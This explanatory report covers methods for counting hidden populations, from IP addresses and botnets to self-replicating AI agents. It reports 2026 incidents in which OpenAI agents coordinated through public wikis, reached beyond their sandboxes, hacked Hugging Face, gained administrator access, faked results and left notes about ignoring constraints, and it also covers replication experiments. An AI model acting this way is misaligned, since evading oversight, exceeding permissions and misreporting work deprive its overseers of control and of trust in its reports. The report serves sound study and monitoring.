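The team combined seven sources of data from January 2011 to March 2013. For one source, they sent test messages to every allocated internet address in four rounds and recorded which ones replied. The others included Wikipedia's edit histories, the logs of an online gaming platform, a list of suspected spam senders and traffic records from a university's router. The test messages found 524 million used addresses, and all seven sources together found 714 million. The team estimated that 950 million to 1.09 billion were in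 use, so the seven sources had missed roughly a quarter to a third of them.

Addresses were far from equally easy to see. Servers tend to answer test messages, while home computers are more likely to turn up in a gaming log. To deal with this, the team used log-linear models, which need at least three lists. With three lists, there are seven groups of hosts that somebody has seen: those on all three, those on each pair and those on only one. If abc is the number on all three lists, ab the number on the first two but not the third, a the number on the first alone, and so on, then one such model estimates the number on no list as

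(abc × a × b × c) / (ab × ac × bc)

This allows any two lists to favour the same hosts. It assumes only that the connection between them is equally strong whether or not a host is on the third list. In the example with easy and hard hosts, a third observer who catches 50% of the easy ones and 10% of the hard ones would raise the estimate from 15,400 to about 17,200, which is closer to the true 20,000 but still too low.

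Zander and colleagues tested the methods on totals they already knew. For each source, they estimated the total number of addresses using only those that at least one other source had also recorded. The two-list formula got one source right and was too low for the other six. The log-linear models got five right and one nearly right. Both methods underestimated the size of the list of addresses that answered test messages, almost half of which appeared in no other source, but the log-linear estimate was much closer.

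The team refused to give standard errors for the two-list formula because these would have made it look far more accurate than it was. A confidence interval accounts for random sampling error but not for errors in the assumptions. When Böck and colleagues tested their own method of converting addresses into hosts by simulating observers who missed many devices in any given hour, the true number fell outside the 95% interval.

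The 2017 study estimated that 1.2 billion addresses were in use at the end of 2014. This estimate excludes addresses that no source could record, such as the address of a firewalled printer that never contacts other machines or replies to them. An agent that carries its own weights and rarely contacts other machines could also go unrecorded.

The same study describes a way for companies to compare lists without showing them to one another. Each company scrambles its list with a secret key and passes it to the next, which scrambles it again with its own key. The order of scrambling doesn't matter, so an address on two companies' lists ends up as the same meaningless number on both, and the companies can count the matches without learning which addresses matched. Companies with logs of AI agents have similar reasons to keep them private, and could use this method if they had recorded the same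 identifier.

### Two views of a peer-to-peer botnet

Researchers can list the bots in a peer-to-peer botnet with a crawler, like the one that counted Storm's bots, or with a sensor, a computer they add to the botnet that waits for bots to contact it. The two methods can produce very different lists. Rossow, Andriesse and colleagues used both on seven botnets for 24 hours in November 2012 (*SoK*, 2013). They had added the sensors three weeks earlier so that many bots would have the sensors' addresses.

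The table gives Rossow and colleagues' address counts for three of the botnets, which they treated as lower bounds. The last column applies the two-list formula, which they did not use.

| Botnet | Crawler | Sensor | Both | Formula |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sality, version 3 | 22,351 | 912,090 | 19,583 | 1.04 million |
| Zeus | 63,976 | 193,495 | 55,989 | 221,000 |
| ZeroAccess, version 2 (one of four networks) | 350,436 | 443,039 | 254,946 | 609,000 |

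The crawler's count of Sality bots was too low by a factor of at least 40. A Sality bot gives out only one address per request, from a list that includes only bots that accept incoming connections. Most bots don't accept them because they are behind a NAT router or firewall.

The sensor recorded 88% of the addresses that the Sality crawler found, but it may have recorded a smaller share of the whole botnet. The crawler found mainly well-connected bots, which may have been more likely than the rest to receive the sensor's address. If so, the estimate of 1.04 million addresses is too low.

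Zeus bots had permanent IDs, which are a better check on the formula's result than addresses. By the end of the day, the number of IDs seen by the sensor was levelling off at about 140,000, well below the 221,000 in the table. About 19% of the IDs had used more than one address that day. The population was also changing, with up to 25,000 new IDs appearing in a day.

For ZeroAccess, the sensor recorded only 73% of the addresses on the crawler's list, probably because ZeroAccess bots pass on addresses without checking them, so many of the crawler's entries were invalid. An address with no bot behind it cannot contact the sensor, so it inflates the estimate by making the crawler's list longer without adding to the overlap.

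### Estimating Conficker C from its scanning

Conficker C looked for other infected machines by trying random addresses. *Hierarchical Models for Indirect Observation in Botnet Population Estimation* (Weaver, 2010) used records of these attempts from a private network that covered about 0.15% of IPv4 addresses. The network received attempts from 33.6 million addresses in 51 days. eWEEK's *Conficker Infection Analysis Turns Spotlight on Number of Compromises* reports that Kaspersky Lab found only 200,652 addresses in the worm's peer-to-peer network over a single day, although one of the company's researchers put the total number of infected machines in the millions.

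Weaver argues that simple capture-recapture doesn't suit botnets, because it treats all infected addresses as equally visible when some are much easier to see than others. An address with 100 infected machines behind it shows up if any of them is active, while an address that passes between one infected machine and 99 clean ones shows up only while the infected machine has it.

Weaver's alternative estimates the number of infected machines from the rate at which one machine makes attempts. Porras and colleagues had run the worm on a test machine, which settled at about 200 attempts every five minutes, or 2,400 an hour. A network with 0.15% of all addresses should receive 3.6 of those each hour. If one internet provider's customers send 3,600 attempts to the network in an hour, then about 1,000 infected machines are probably running there, however many addresses they use. This method requires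 no matching, and it misses few active machines, since the chance that one sends nothing to the network in a given hour is under 3%.

The estimate's accuracy depends on the assumed rate of attempts per machine. If real machines sent half as many attempts as the test machine, the provider would have 2,000 infected machines. The rate also changes over time. The test machine began at 1,000 to 2,000 attempts every five minutes and took about two hours to slow down, so Weaver's model includes bursts of activity when a machine restarts. Weaver warns that if both the number of machines and their rates are unknown, it is hard to tell from the data whether there are many slow machines or a few fast ones.

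The attempts also have to come from Conficker, and Weaver considered the pattern that identifies them highly reliable. But when CAIDA looked for the same kind of traffic with its own telescope, it found a background of false matches from up to 400,000 hosts an hour before 17 March.

Every machine infected with Conficker C ran the same code, so researchers could learn about millions of machines by studying one. But an AI agent chooses its actions as it runs. The Toronto worm, for example, attacked each host differently, so a rate measured on one copy might not hold for others.

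### When a search finds nothing

Suppose investigators check 3,000 hosts, chosen at random from the whole internet, and find no self-replicating agents. If the share of hosts with an agent is p, the chance that n random checks find no agents is (1 − p)^n. This falls to 5% when p is about 3/n, so 3/n is the 95% upper limit on the share. With 3,000 checks, the limit is 0.1%. If the true share were any higher, such a search would find at least one agent more than 95% of the time.

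On an internet with a billion hosts, a limit of 0.1% would still allow a million infected ones. To lower the limit to 1,000 hosts, the investigators would need to check three million hosts at random and find no agents. If their test detects only half of the agents on the hosts they check, they would need to check six million.

The checks also have to be independent. Investigators learn less from checking 3,000 machines at 30 companies than from checking 3,000 machines at 3,000 companies, because machines at the same company tend to have the same defences.

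Random selection is the hardest condition to meet, because investigators can only check machines whose owners let them. They might check 3,000 company servers with good monitoring software because these are the easiest to inspect, but such servers are probably also among the hardest to infect. If the investigators found nothing, they could put an upper limit on the infected share of similar servers, but not of television boxes or forgotten GPU servers. Checking ten times as many machines wouldn't fix this if the search still left those out.

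The public evidence that no population of self-replicating agents exists does not come from random checks. According to Futurism's *Be Fruitful and Multiply*, O'Reilly, an outside expert who commented on Palisade's experiments, knew of nobody who had done the same outside a laboratory with models that run locally. Someone in the field might well hear about such a case, so the remark is some evidence. But neither the remark nor the lack of news reports provides a number of checks to put into the formula.

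Even a proper random search measures the population only at the time of the search. A population of 1,000 hosts that doubled every day would grow to 128,000 in a week.

### Growth curves and Code Red

Researchers use growth models to project how large a population could become. The standard one for worms is logistic growth. Let K be the number of vulnerable hosts, I the number already infected, and r the number of new victims that each infected host finds per hour while nearly all the targets are still free. As the worm spreads, more of its attempts reach hosts that it has already infected, so the number of new infections per hour is

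r × I × (1 − I/K)

Growth peaks at r × K/4 new hosts an hour, when half of the vulnerable hosts are infected. It then slows toward zero as I approaches K, so the curve of infections over time is S-shaped.

Code Red's outbreak on 19 July 2001 had roughly this shape, and the earlier figures give two estimates of r. Each infected host tried about 11 random addresses a second, and about 360,000 of the 4.3 billion addresses had a vulnerable machine, so a host should have found about 3.3 victims an hour. But the observed peak of just over 2,000 newly infected hosts a minute implies an r of only about 1.3 an hour. Congested networks probably lost many of the worm's attempts, and the router failure at the peak makes the observed figure uncertain. Even so, the estimate based on the worm's scanning rate was too high by a factor of two or more, even though the number of targets was known.

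Predicting the final size during an outbreak is harder, because the early data contain almost no information about K. When Code Red had infected 3,600 hosts, its growth was only 1% slower than it would have been with unlimited targets, so nobody could have told from the curve whether the worm would stop at 360,000 hosts or 36 million.

The model also assumes that a worm's spread slows only because it runs out of machines to infect. Code Red was programmed to stop spreading at midnight, and its August outbreak rose and fell with office hours. Some models include a term for cleaning infected machines, but they require an estimate of how fast owners will do it.

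### Palisade's 13,000 copies

Palisade Research built a public simulator to show what could happen if agents spread as well on the real internet as they did in its experiments. According to The Decoder's *AI agents can now hack computers and copy themselves*, the simulator uses the success rates and copying times measured in those experiments and assumes an unlimited supply of targets. In the simulation, Claude Opus produced 13,000 copies in twelve hours.

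Simple arithmetic gives nearly the same figure. Air and colleagues report that each replication took 30 to 60 minutes and that Opus 4.6 succeeded 81% of the time. If every agent makes one attempt every 45 minutes, the population multiplies by 1.81 each round. After 16 rounds, one agent becomes about 13,300. The table shows how much this total depends on the inputs.

| Success rate | Time per attempt | Agents after 12 hours |
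| --- | --- | --- |
| 81% | 30 minutes | 1.5 million |
| 81% | 45 minutes | 13,300 |
| 81% | 60 minutes | 1,200 |
| 6% | 45 minutes | 3 |
| 81% for the first agent, 6% for its copies | 45 minutes | 22 |

The last row is closest to what Palisade tested. Because Opus installed a Qwen model rather than itself, any further copies would have to come from Qwen, which left a copy ready to launch the next attack in about 6% of trials. A population that starts with one Opus agent would then grow to about 22 in twelve hours, and would reach 13,000 only if the copies were as capable as Opus.

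A constant success rate is also doubtful. When Air and colleagues restarted Qwen's copies from saved snapshots and gave them new targets, the success rate fell from 19% for the first copy to 9% for the second and 6% for the third. The targets had different weaknesses, so the decline doesn't prove that later copies are worse. The rates also exclude refusals, and the model refused in 327 of 421 runs at the third step.

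The simulated agents also never have to search for machines with the GPUs they need. The model that Opus installed needs two data-centre GPUs, so 13,000 copies would occupy 26,000, which would cost $65,000 to $104,000 an hour to rent at the prices the team quotes. If the internet had only 500 vulnerable GPU servers, a logistic curve would level off at 500, however good the agents were.

The arithmetic also assumes that nobody removes a copy. Companies take a median of ten days to detect an intruder, according to figures the team cites, so this assumption is fairly reasonable over twelve hours but would be poor over several weeks.

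The simulation doesn't predict when an outbreak would happen, so events can't directly confirm or refute it. No outbreak was confirmed between May 2026, when Palisade published its experiments, and the end of October. That could mean that real targets are much harder to find and break into than Palisade's, or that nobody had released such an agent.

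## Counts of AI agents found on public websites in 2026

In September 2026, researchers outside OpenAI reported that its agents had left thousands of messages on websites where nobody had invited them. These agents were not self-replicating, and OpenAI had launched them and could stop them. But outsiders had to find and count them from scattered public traces, as they would with self-replicating agents. A few investigators also counted a similar group from inside the company, with far better data.

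### The messages on DseWiki

The largest find was on DseWiki, a German-language wiki for software developers. It is based in Graz, Austria, as Cornelißen points out in *Wie OpenAIs Agenten ein Grazer Wiki übernahmen* (2026), though most press reports called it a German website. The wiki is about 25 years old and had received only about 20 edits in the previous decade, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026).

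*Discovery of a new OpenAI agent message board*, published on 4 September by Sydney Von Arx, Cormac Slade Byrd, Spencer Kitts and Thomas Larsen, describes what happened on DseWiki. Willison (2026) summarises their timeline in *OpenAI’s rogue agents were caught communicating via public wikis*. On 11 May, agents made test edits on a practice page of another wiki. On 24 May, they began posting lists of links on DseWiki, and on 2 June a moderator noticed the spam and removed it. Activity surged on 16 June, with about 13,000 edits over the next week, and fell to zero on 22 June. It resumed for the last time on 1 and 2 July. The agents seem to have been taking a timed research test and leaving answers for one another.

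Published totals range from 13,400 posts in Cornelißen's article to 18,000 messages in Ars Technica's *OpenAI agents discussed ways to escape their sandbox on public wiki* (2026). Part of the difference may come from what each writer counted. ICTbusiness' *OpenAI Agents Utilize Dormant German Wiki as Coordination Hub*, for example, reports about 18,000 posts and nearly 17,000 edits. Some agents also made backup copies of pages after the moderator started deleting them, so a count of posts can include the same message twice.

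None of these totals is a count of agents. The closest figure is the 3,700 different names that the agents gave themselves, as Ars Technica reports. The true number of agents could be well above or well below that, because one agent can use several names and several agents can share one. Sharing seems quite likely here, since roughly half the accounts had names that referred to OpenAI, such as "OpenAIResearcher", according to Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website*.

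Those names were also one reason the researchers attributed the posts to OpenAI, although anyone's agent can call itself OpenAIResearcher. ICTbusiness reports that about 98.5% of the edits came from Microsoft's Azure cloud, which OpenAI often uses. Azure has many other customers, so this is better evidence that the edits had a common source than that the source was OpenAI. The timing was more suggestive, since Nolan reports that the agents' activity stopped abruptly after visitors connected with known OpenAI web addresses came to the wiki. The researchers inferred that OpenAI employees had found the messages and shut the agents down.

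That inference is reasonable, but an abrupt stop could also mean that the test had finished. The researchers acknowledged that the attribution was partly an educated guess, but OpenAI confirmed that the agents were its own.

### Three months unnoticed

The moderator noticed the activity after nine days, although Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI agents hijacked a German wiki for two months, researchers say*, writes that nobody noticed it until late August. It looked like spam on one small wiki, and no outsider publicly connected it with a group of AI agents until Von Arx and Slade Byrd went looking for such groups. By then, about three months had passed since the first posts on DseWiki and nearly two since the last.

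The researchers started looking because of the news in July that OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, not because of an alarm or complaint. They asked Kimi K3, a Chinese AI model, to suggest kinds of websites that agents might have been able to write to. They then used a script to check its suggestions, which included old wikis.

DseWiki was an unusually easy place to count posts. It resembled a network telescope because everyone else made only about two edits a year, so almost anything that arrived in June was part of the incident. The researchers therefore didn't need a test to separate agents from people, and avoided the false alarms such tests produce. The wiki's edit history also preserved the deleted pages, and SiliconANGLE says the researchers used it to rebuild them. If the agents had posted on a busy site, or one that keeps no history, there might have been nothing to count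 by August.

### The search for more websites

Once the DseWiki data was public, others could search for the same names and phrases elsewhere. Jonas Wiedermann-Möller, an independent researcher in Germany, gave the data to his own AI agent and was sharing more sites within hours. He belongs to a volunteer group called Swarmchasers, which had traced likely activity to at least 14 websites by 10 September, according to Axios.

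In a Reuters report on 9 September, Satter and Seetharaman reviewed the findings of six investigators or groups. Many had matched strings of text or usernames from DseWiki with those on other sites. Some had looked for answers to the same obscure questions, such as how common cancer is in Iowa. In some cases the investigators could also trace the activity to addresses in Azure.

Everyone Satter and Seetharaman spoke to agreed that there were more than 10 further sites. Andrew Yoon of the nonprofit CivAI counted 18, and Von Arx's group had 23 "credible finds". *OpenAI’s rogue AI agents reached at least 12 more websites, researchers say* (Nolan, 2026), published the same day, gave a lower figure. According to Axios, Von Arx's group had added only 10 sites to its published report, so at least some of the disagreement was probably about how much evidence a site needed to be listed.

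The finds also varied widely in size. Agents made close to 30 edits between May and July on a chemistry wiki that a Massachusetts high school teacher set up in 2008. On some text-sharing sites, they exchanged more than 100 messages about the Iowa cancer question. A public statistics page at Vanderbilt University recorded tens of thousands of visits to one news link, which the software developer Kenneth DeGraff connected with the agents. These figures can't be meaningfully added together, because a program can visit a link thousands of times while leaving one message.

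Much of this remained unconfirmed. Reuters could not verify every site, and several of the owners it contacted did not reply. Volunteers could read the messages on most of the new sites but had not traced them to any company. A match on a long, odd string from DseWiki is still fairly strong evidence of a connection, much stronger than a match on an ordinary-looking username, because an unrelated person is unlikely to have typed the same string in the same month.

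The method finds agents that resemble known ones. It would miss a group that used ordinary names, took a different test or left its notes somewhere search engines don't cover. Von Arx told Reuters, "We have no idea how much is out there."

Capture-recapture would probably greatly underestimate the number of affected sites, because the investigators mostly started from the same DseWiki data and many posted their finds where the others could see them.

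The discovery dates could also mislead people. The number of known sites rose from one to more than twenty within five days in September because more people were looking, but most of the known activity had taken place between May and July. A graph of sites by discovery date would appear to show an outbreak in September.

Site owners can find traces that volunteers can't see. On 5 October, the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, published the results of its own investigation (Greig 2026, *Wikimedia Foundation*). It found attempted Wikipedia edits by OpenAI agents that had never appeared on the site. It also found that agents, likely OpenAI's, had written notes about their tasks in a note-taking tool the foundation hosts. The notes did not appear to have led to any coordination. The foundation published a list of the edits, which lets others check that part of its findings.

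### A count from inside OpenAI

The investigators of the Hugging Face break-in had much better data. In July, OpenAI was testing agents on hacking tasks, some of which were impossible. Agents that should have been isolated from one another found a way to share messages, and many then attacked Hugging Face. Researchers think this was a separate group from the agents on the wikis.

OpenAI let three outside investigators work in its offices for a total of six days. Two came from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) mainly covers the week of 7 to 13 July. It found that roughly 1,200 agents had used the main message board, sending more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands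 of agents in these experiments, so only a small minority used the board.

The investigators had a copy of the board and about 1,300 transcripts, each recording the actions and reasoning of one agent's run. The copy contained 1.2 million entries, but most were fragments of files that agents had split up to post them. After the investigators reassembled the fragments, they had about 6,000 files, 63,000 other messages, and a few thousand items that were harder to classify. Counting entries would have overstated the traffic by a factor of about 17.

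To check whether the transcripts covered all the agents, METR picked 100 messages at random, excluding files, and had an AI agent search for the action that wrote each one. The AI agent found the exact action for 93 messages. For 6 others, it found the agent that probably wrote the message but couldn't find the exact action, usually because part of the transcript was missing. It could not find an author for the last message.

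METR concluded that the agents in its transcripts produced well over 95% of the activity on the board, and that the transcripts captured a bit over 90% of it because many have gaps. The sample alone barely supports the first figure. It had one failure in 100, so the usual 95% confidence interval for the share of messages written by agents missing from the transcripts runs from almost zero to about 5.4%.

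A share of messages can also differ from a share of agents, because an agent that posted 500 times is far more likely to appear in the sample than one that posted once. If 1% of the 63,000 messages came from agents missing from the transcripts, and each of those agents posted only once, there would be 630 of them, and the total would be about 1,800 instead of 1,200. The sample can't rule out this extreme case, but it is probably far from the truth, because OpenAI had selected most of the transcripts by searching two models' runs for the name of the board.

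The same check had already exposed a much larger gap. OpenAI initially supplied about 285 transcripts, which it had selected for signs of the break-in. The investigators sampled 100 messages, 15 of which concerned the attack on Hugging Face, and could trace only 3 of the 15 to agents in the transcripts. OpenAI searched more thoroughly and found 6. A larger sample suggested that the transcripts covered roughly 30% of the relevant activity, and OpenAI then provided the bigger set. A count of agents from the first set would have missed more than three-quarters of them.

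METR acknowledges the serious weaknesses that remain. The transcripts were so long that the investigators had to delegate most of the reading to AI agents, which made mistakes. One left a large amount of data out of an early chart, and another reported nonexistent differences between two datasets. These analysis agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, the same model that about 5% of the agents under investigation used. METR did not notice the analysis agents lying but isn't confident it would have.

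The agents may also have tampered with the evidence. Agents had faked results in more than 7% of the transcripts, though all the cases the investigators found were small experiments and easy to spot. The copy of the board dates from 20 July, and by then agents had gained administrator access to the system that stored it. The investigators think it unlikely that agents altered or deleted many messages, but they can't rule it out. The copy also doesn't include messages that agents exchanged elsewhere.

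Names caused confusion even here. One of the main organisers called itself PHASEONE, followed by a suffix, to distinguish itself from PHASEONE10841, an earlier agent with the same task. The investigators at first thought "PHASEONE" meant a stage of a project, and learned only on their third visit that it was an agent's name. Another agent lost part of its record when its machine reset, and later saw its own messages on the board but did not remember sending them.

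### Posts per agent

Dividing 70,000 messages and files by 1,200 agents gives about 58 per agent. If the agents on DseWiki had posted at the same rate, about 310 of them would have written its 18,000 posts, which is less than a tenth of the number of names.

This calculation has a respectable precedent in Weaver's estimate for Conficker C, but researchers had measured how much traffic one infected machine produced, whereas nobody has measured how often the agents on DseWiki posted.

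The number of messages per agent changed over time even on the board that METR studied. Three hours after the first message, 53 agents had sent 1,188 messages, or about 22 each. After six hours, 76 agents had sent 1,953, or about 26 each. These early counts leave out files, which make up less than a tenth of the final total. The table applies several possible rates to the 18,000 posts.

| Posts per agent | Basis | Agents on DseWiki |
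| --- | --- | --- |
| 58 | The Hugging Face board, whole period | 310 |
| 26 | The same board after six hours | 700 |
| 22 | The same board after three hours | 800 |
| 4.9 | One agent for every name on DseWiki | 3,700 |
| 1 | A different agent for every post | 18,000 |

58 is probably too high for the wiki. Some of the agents on the Hugging Face board ran for days and had time to join long projects, while those on DseWiki had a time limit. About 95% of the agents in METR's data also ran on a research model that OpenAI describes as highly persistent, and a less persistent model might give up on a conversation sooner. If 58 is too high, there were more than 310 agents on the wiki, but these reasons aren't enough to estimate how many more.

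Board messages and wiki edits aren't equivalent units either. A message was often a single line of abbreviations, while one edit could add a long list of links, so an agent might need twenty messages to share what it could put into one edit. Backup copies of wiki pages skew the comparison in the opposite direction, because they add posts without adding agents.

An average also describes the agents' behaviour poorly. One organiser sent about 10% of all the assignments on the board during its active periods, and more than 3,000 messages were automatic logs. If a few agents on DseWiki were equally busy, they could account for a large share of its posts, which would make the number of posts a poor guide to the number of other agents. A single program could easily have made the surge of 13,000 edits in a week, which is about 77 an hour.

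The published totals may also leave out agents that only read the messages. A transcript can show that an agent looked at a board, but a wiki's edit history records only the agents that wrote something. An agent could have copied an answer from DseWiki without appearing in any of the totals.

OpenAI could supply the missing rate from its logs of the wiki agents, but anyone with those logs could count the agents directly.

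### Accounts and owners on Moltbook

Moltbook is a social network where AI agents post and people are supposed only to watch. Unlike DseWiki, it invited agents to take part. The agents had accounts, so the site could report a total without anyone searching for traces. It opened on 28 January 2026, and more than 150,000 agents registered within 72 hours. By 31 January, the site was receiving nearly 43,000 posts a day, fewer than one for every three accounts.

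In early February, the site reported about 1.5 million registered agents. The security company Wiz found the site's database badly protected and saw that these accounts belonged to about 17,000 human owners, an average of roughly 88 each. Owners could register accounts in bulk, and the site had no way to check that an account belonged to an AI, so many of the 1.5 million accounts may never have been used by a working agent.

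Neither figure shows how many agents were acting on their own. Researchers at Tsinghua University tried to find out from the timing of the agents' posts. Many of the agents used a program called OpenClaw, which wakes an agent at regular intervals to check for things to do. An agent left alone should therefore post at fairly even intervals, while one whose owner keeps telling it what to post should post much less regularly.

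The study measured this with the coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation of the gaps between posts divided by their average. An account with gaps of 4, 4, 5 and 3 hours has an average gap of 4 hours and a coefficient of about 0.2. An account that posts four times in half an hour and then again fifteen and a half hours later also has an average gap of about 4 hours, but its coefficient is about 1.7.

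The study classed accounts below 0.5 as autonomous and those above 1.0 as influenced by people. By this standard, 15.3% of the active accounts were autonomous, 54.8% were influenced by people, and about 30% fell in between. A 44-hour shutdown of the site provided a partial check. Agents had to reconnect afterwards, and those classed as influenced by people tended to return first, as expected if their owners were paying attention.

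The method depends on knowing how an agent's software schedules its work. A person could run a simple script that posts every four hours, and the method would classify it as autonomous. An agent that posts whenever it finishes a task would look irregular even if nobody had intervened for a month. The agents on DseWiki probably didn't post on a fixed schedule either, since they posted in the middle of a test, so the same thresholds would be of little use for classifying them. The method also needs several posts from each account, so it can't classify the many accounts that posted once or never.

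Comments were even more concentrated than accounts. According to the study, four accounts wrote 32% of all comments at one stage, and their share of activity fell to 0.5% after the site intervened. An estimate of the number of agents based on comment volume would have fallen sharply when those four accounts went quiet.

Even the autonomous accounts generally had an owner who had set them up and could turn them off.

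### How long disclosure took

OpenAI knew about the messages on DseWiki before the public did but hasn't said when it learned of them. Nolan reports that unnamed employees told Reuters they had known for weeks and that executives had pressed them to keep quiet. OpenAI denied that its lawyers had pressured anyone. If the researchers are right about why the activity stopped, somebody at the company knew by 22 June, more than ten weeks before the report came out.

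OpenAI confirmed its role in the wiki incident on 5 September and promised a framework for disclosing such incidents, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks*. On 16 September it published *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, together with six reports of unexpected or concerning behaviour by its models. Two of the reports describe agents communicating without permission. In one, agents exchanged progress reports and requests for help through an internal software store. In the other, agents told to use only local files uploaded files to public websites for other agents to read.

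OpenAI's incident reports give outsiders little data for a count. *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue* (Forlini, 2026) describes one report of a model in training that left itself notes 27 times about ignoring its usual constraints, but other reports that specify only that something happened "many" times or more than once. The framework is also voluntary, so OpenAI can still choose which incidents to publish.

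No law in the United States required OpenAI to disclose the wiki incident, according to Nolan. In the European Union, the AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to report serious incidents to regulators within 15 days, and the most severe within two days. The European Commission confirmed that it had received a report about the wiki from OpenAI but would not say when. The deadlines may not have applied. The Next Web points out that the code of practice OpenAI signed sets them for security breaches and serious harm, and that a wiki full of agents' messages doesn't clearly fit either category.

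The Hugging Face investigation reached the public sooner, about six weeks after the attack, but OpenAI decided what it would cover. The investigation left out a later break-in to OpenAI's own systems, and OpenAI could remove non-public information from the report. David Krueger, an AI researcher at the University of Montreal, told Nolan that groups like METR depend on OpenAI's goodwill for access. METR took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models. It says that OpenAI redacted nothing important to its conclusions beyond what the report notes. It also admits that it made some drafting and redaction decisions partly to avoid discouraging companies from inviting investigators.

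Some website owners heard from OpenAI only after journalists became involved. Helmut Leitner, who hosts DseWiki and five of the other affected wikis, told Reuters that the company hadn't contacted him. A few hours after Reuters presented its findings to OpenAI, he received an unsigned email about the incident. The University of Toronto, whose link-shortening service the agents had allegedly used, said shortly after the story appeared that OpenAI had now contacted it. By then, DseWiki's operator had spent hours deleting the messages by hand.

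## How botnets were shut down

OpenAI could stop the agents on DseWiki because it ran them, but a botnet runs on strangers' machines that criminals control. Defenders have to block or take over the channel the criminals use to send commands, usually with help from courts, police and companies in several countries. They have become good at this, but removing the malware from the machines afterwards is much harder. Since 2021, police have sometimes removed it themselves without asking the owners.

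### A takedown from start to finish

The 2014 operation against GameOver Zeus went through every stage of a takedown. The botnet stole banking passwords from infected PCs and installed Cryptolocker, which encrypted people's files for ransom. The FBI blamed the botnet for more than $100 million in losses, according to the US Department of Justice's *U.S. Leads Multi-National Action Against “Gameover Zeus” Botnet and “Cryptolocker” Ransomware*.

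Investigators start by mapping the control system, because the operators can use any channel left open to regain the others. GameOver Zeus had no central server to seize. *GameOver* (2014), by CrowdStrike, a security company that took part in the operation against the botnet, describes its layers of control. The bots passed updates and lists of other bots among themselves. A bot that lost contact with the rest tried domain names from a computed list, as Conficker's bots did. GameOver Zeus's list had 1,000 new names a week. The operators' own servers sat behind these layers, and proxy machines relayed traffic between those servers and the bots.

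The FBI's Pittsburgh office came across the botnet in June 2012 and gathered about ten technical experts, according to Motherboard's *How the FBI Took Down the Botnet*. By the end of that year, they had decided to attack the botnet as well as pursue its operators. They spent more than another year preparing and kept the plan quiet so that the operators wouldn't destroy evidence.

Redirecting the bots to substitute servers also required legal authority, which prosecutors obtained through civil and criminal orders from a federal court in Pittsburgh. The orders allowed the FBI to record the bots' IP addresses and share them with people who could warn the computers' owners. The US Department of Justice says investigators never looked at the contents of victims' computers.

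The takeover began on 30 May 2014, and police from 11 other countries took part. The investigators had to disable all the layers at nearly the same time. They added fewer than ten machines of their own to the botnet and got the bots to trust these and ignore the criminals' machines. They also got control of the proxies from internet providers and pointed the fallback domain names at a sinkhole. Evgeniy Bogachev, whom prosecutors accuse of running the botnet, noticed within an hour and fought for control for four or five hours, but lost.

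Somebody then had to tell the owners of the infected computers. A sinkhole records IP addresses, and usually only the internet provider knows which customer was using an address at the time. The nonprofit Shadowserver added the GameOver Zeus addresses to the free infection reports it sends network operators every night. The providers could then warn their customers, who had to remove the malware themselves.

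The sinkhole also showed how many infected machines remained. The number fell 31%, from 200,407 in early June to 137,863 on 7 July, according to CRN's *DOJ*. In Britain, the National Crime Agency (2014) reported that the number of addresses reaching the sinkhole fell by two-thirds. The FBI's lead agent, Elliott Peterson, told Motherboard that the botnet had about 300,000 machines at the takeover and, more than a year later, about 30,000. That is a fall of 90%, compared with 37% a year for Conficker infections in the median country.

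CrowdStrike reported a far higher figure of more than two million quarantined machines within five days. It had removed duplicate IDs and addresses, and it called the result a lower bound because machines can share an address. But it also said that researchers and saboteurs had been interfering with the botnet for years, and removing duplicates would not filter out fake bots at many different addresses. The Justice Department's figure seems more plausible because it is closer to Peterson's and to the roughly 140,000 IDs that a sensor recorded in one day in 2012.

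The criminals soon tried again, but they had to start almost from nothing because the defenders still controlled the original botnet. On 10 July 2014, Dell SecureWorks found spam carrying a new version of GameOver Zeus that had no peer-to-peer network and generated 1,000 domain names a day instead of 1,000 a week. The company took over one of those domains and saw 177 infected systems in twelve hours.

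### The Conficker Working Group

The GameOver Zeus investigators had court orders and nearly two years to prepare, but the volunteers who fought Conficker five years earlier had neither. The Rendon Group's *Conficker Working Group* (2011), a study of the volunteers' work funded by the US Department of Homeland Security, draws on interviews with 15 members of the working group.

They knew from a recent failure that money could be a problem. In late 2008, after a spam botnet called Srizbi lost its control servers, the security company FireEye registered the domain names that the bots would try next. FireEye could afford this for only about two weeks, and the botnet's operators then regained control.

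In January 2009, several researchers were registering Conficker's daily domain names by hand and paying for them. Microsoft asked for help from Neustar, which managed the .biz domain. Neustar's Rodney Joffe asked ICANN, which coordinates the internet's naming system, to waive its registration fees. ICANN had never received such a request, but it agreed. Many of the people involved were at a conference in Atlanta on 3 and 4 February, where they organised the group. It eventually listed 30 member organisations, including antivirus companies, universities and the registries that manage top-level domains.

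Conficker A used only five top-level domains, all managed by three companies that joined the group. Conficker B added three more, including China's .cn. The group expected trouble there, but the Chinese authorities agreed to block the names soon after a public holiday. They kept their own sinkhole data, and attempts to share data between China and the United States led to arguments. The other members pooled their data at Georgia Tech, a university that competing companies could accept as neutral.

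When the group announced itself on 12 February, it had already registered every domain name on the worm's daily lists for the next ten days. Microsoft offered $250,000 for information leading to the arrest of the worm's creators, who have still not been publicly identified. Four days later, a new version appeared that could receive updates without using a domain name. Conficker C soon followed, programmed to increase the daily list from 250 names to 50,000 on 1 April.

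The group had less than three weeks to win over registries in more than 100 countries. ICANN had never tried to contact all the country registries in an emergency and had to use whatever contacts it could find. Some registries wanted a court order before blocking a domain name that somebody already owned, and a few thought their national laws forbade the plan. One accused ICANN of threatening it. In the end, the vast majority cooperated.

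Near-complete cooperation was essential. Each machine with Conficker C tried only 500 of the day's 50,000 names, so a single name that the group missed would reach about 1% of those machines that day. But if the group had blocked 99% of the list, 500 names would still have been open. A machine trying 500 names out of 50,000 would hit at least one of them with probability

1 − (1 − 0.01)^500 ≈ 99%

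The creators could have reached nearly every machine in a day by registering all 500 domains. In the older versions, every machine tried the whole list, so a single mistake could do more harm.

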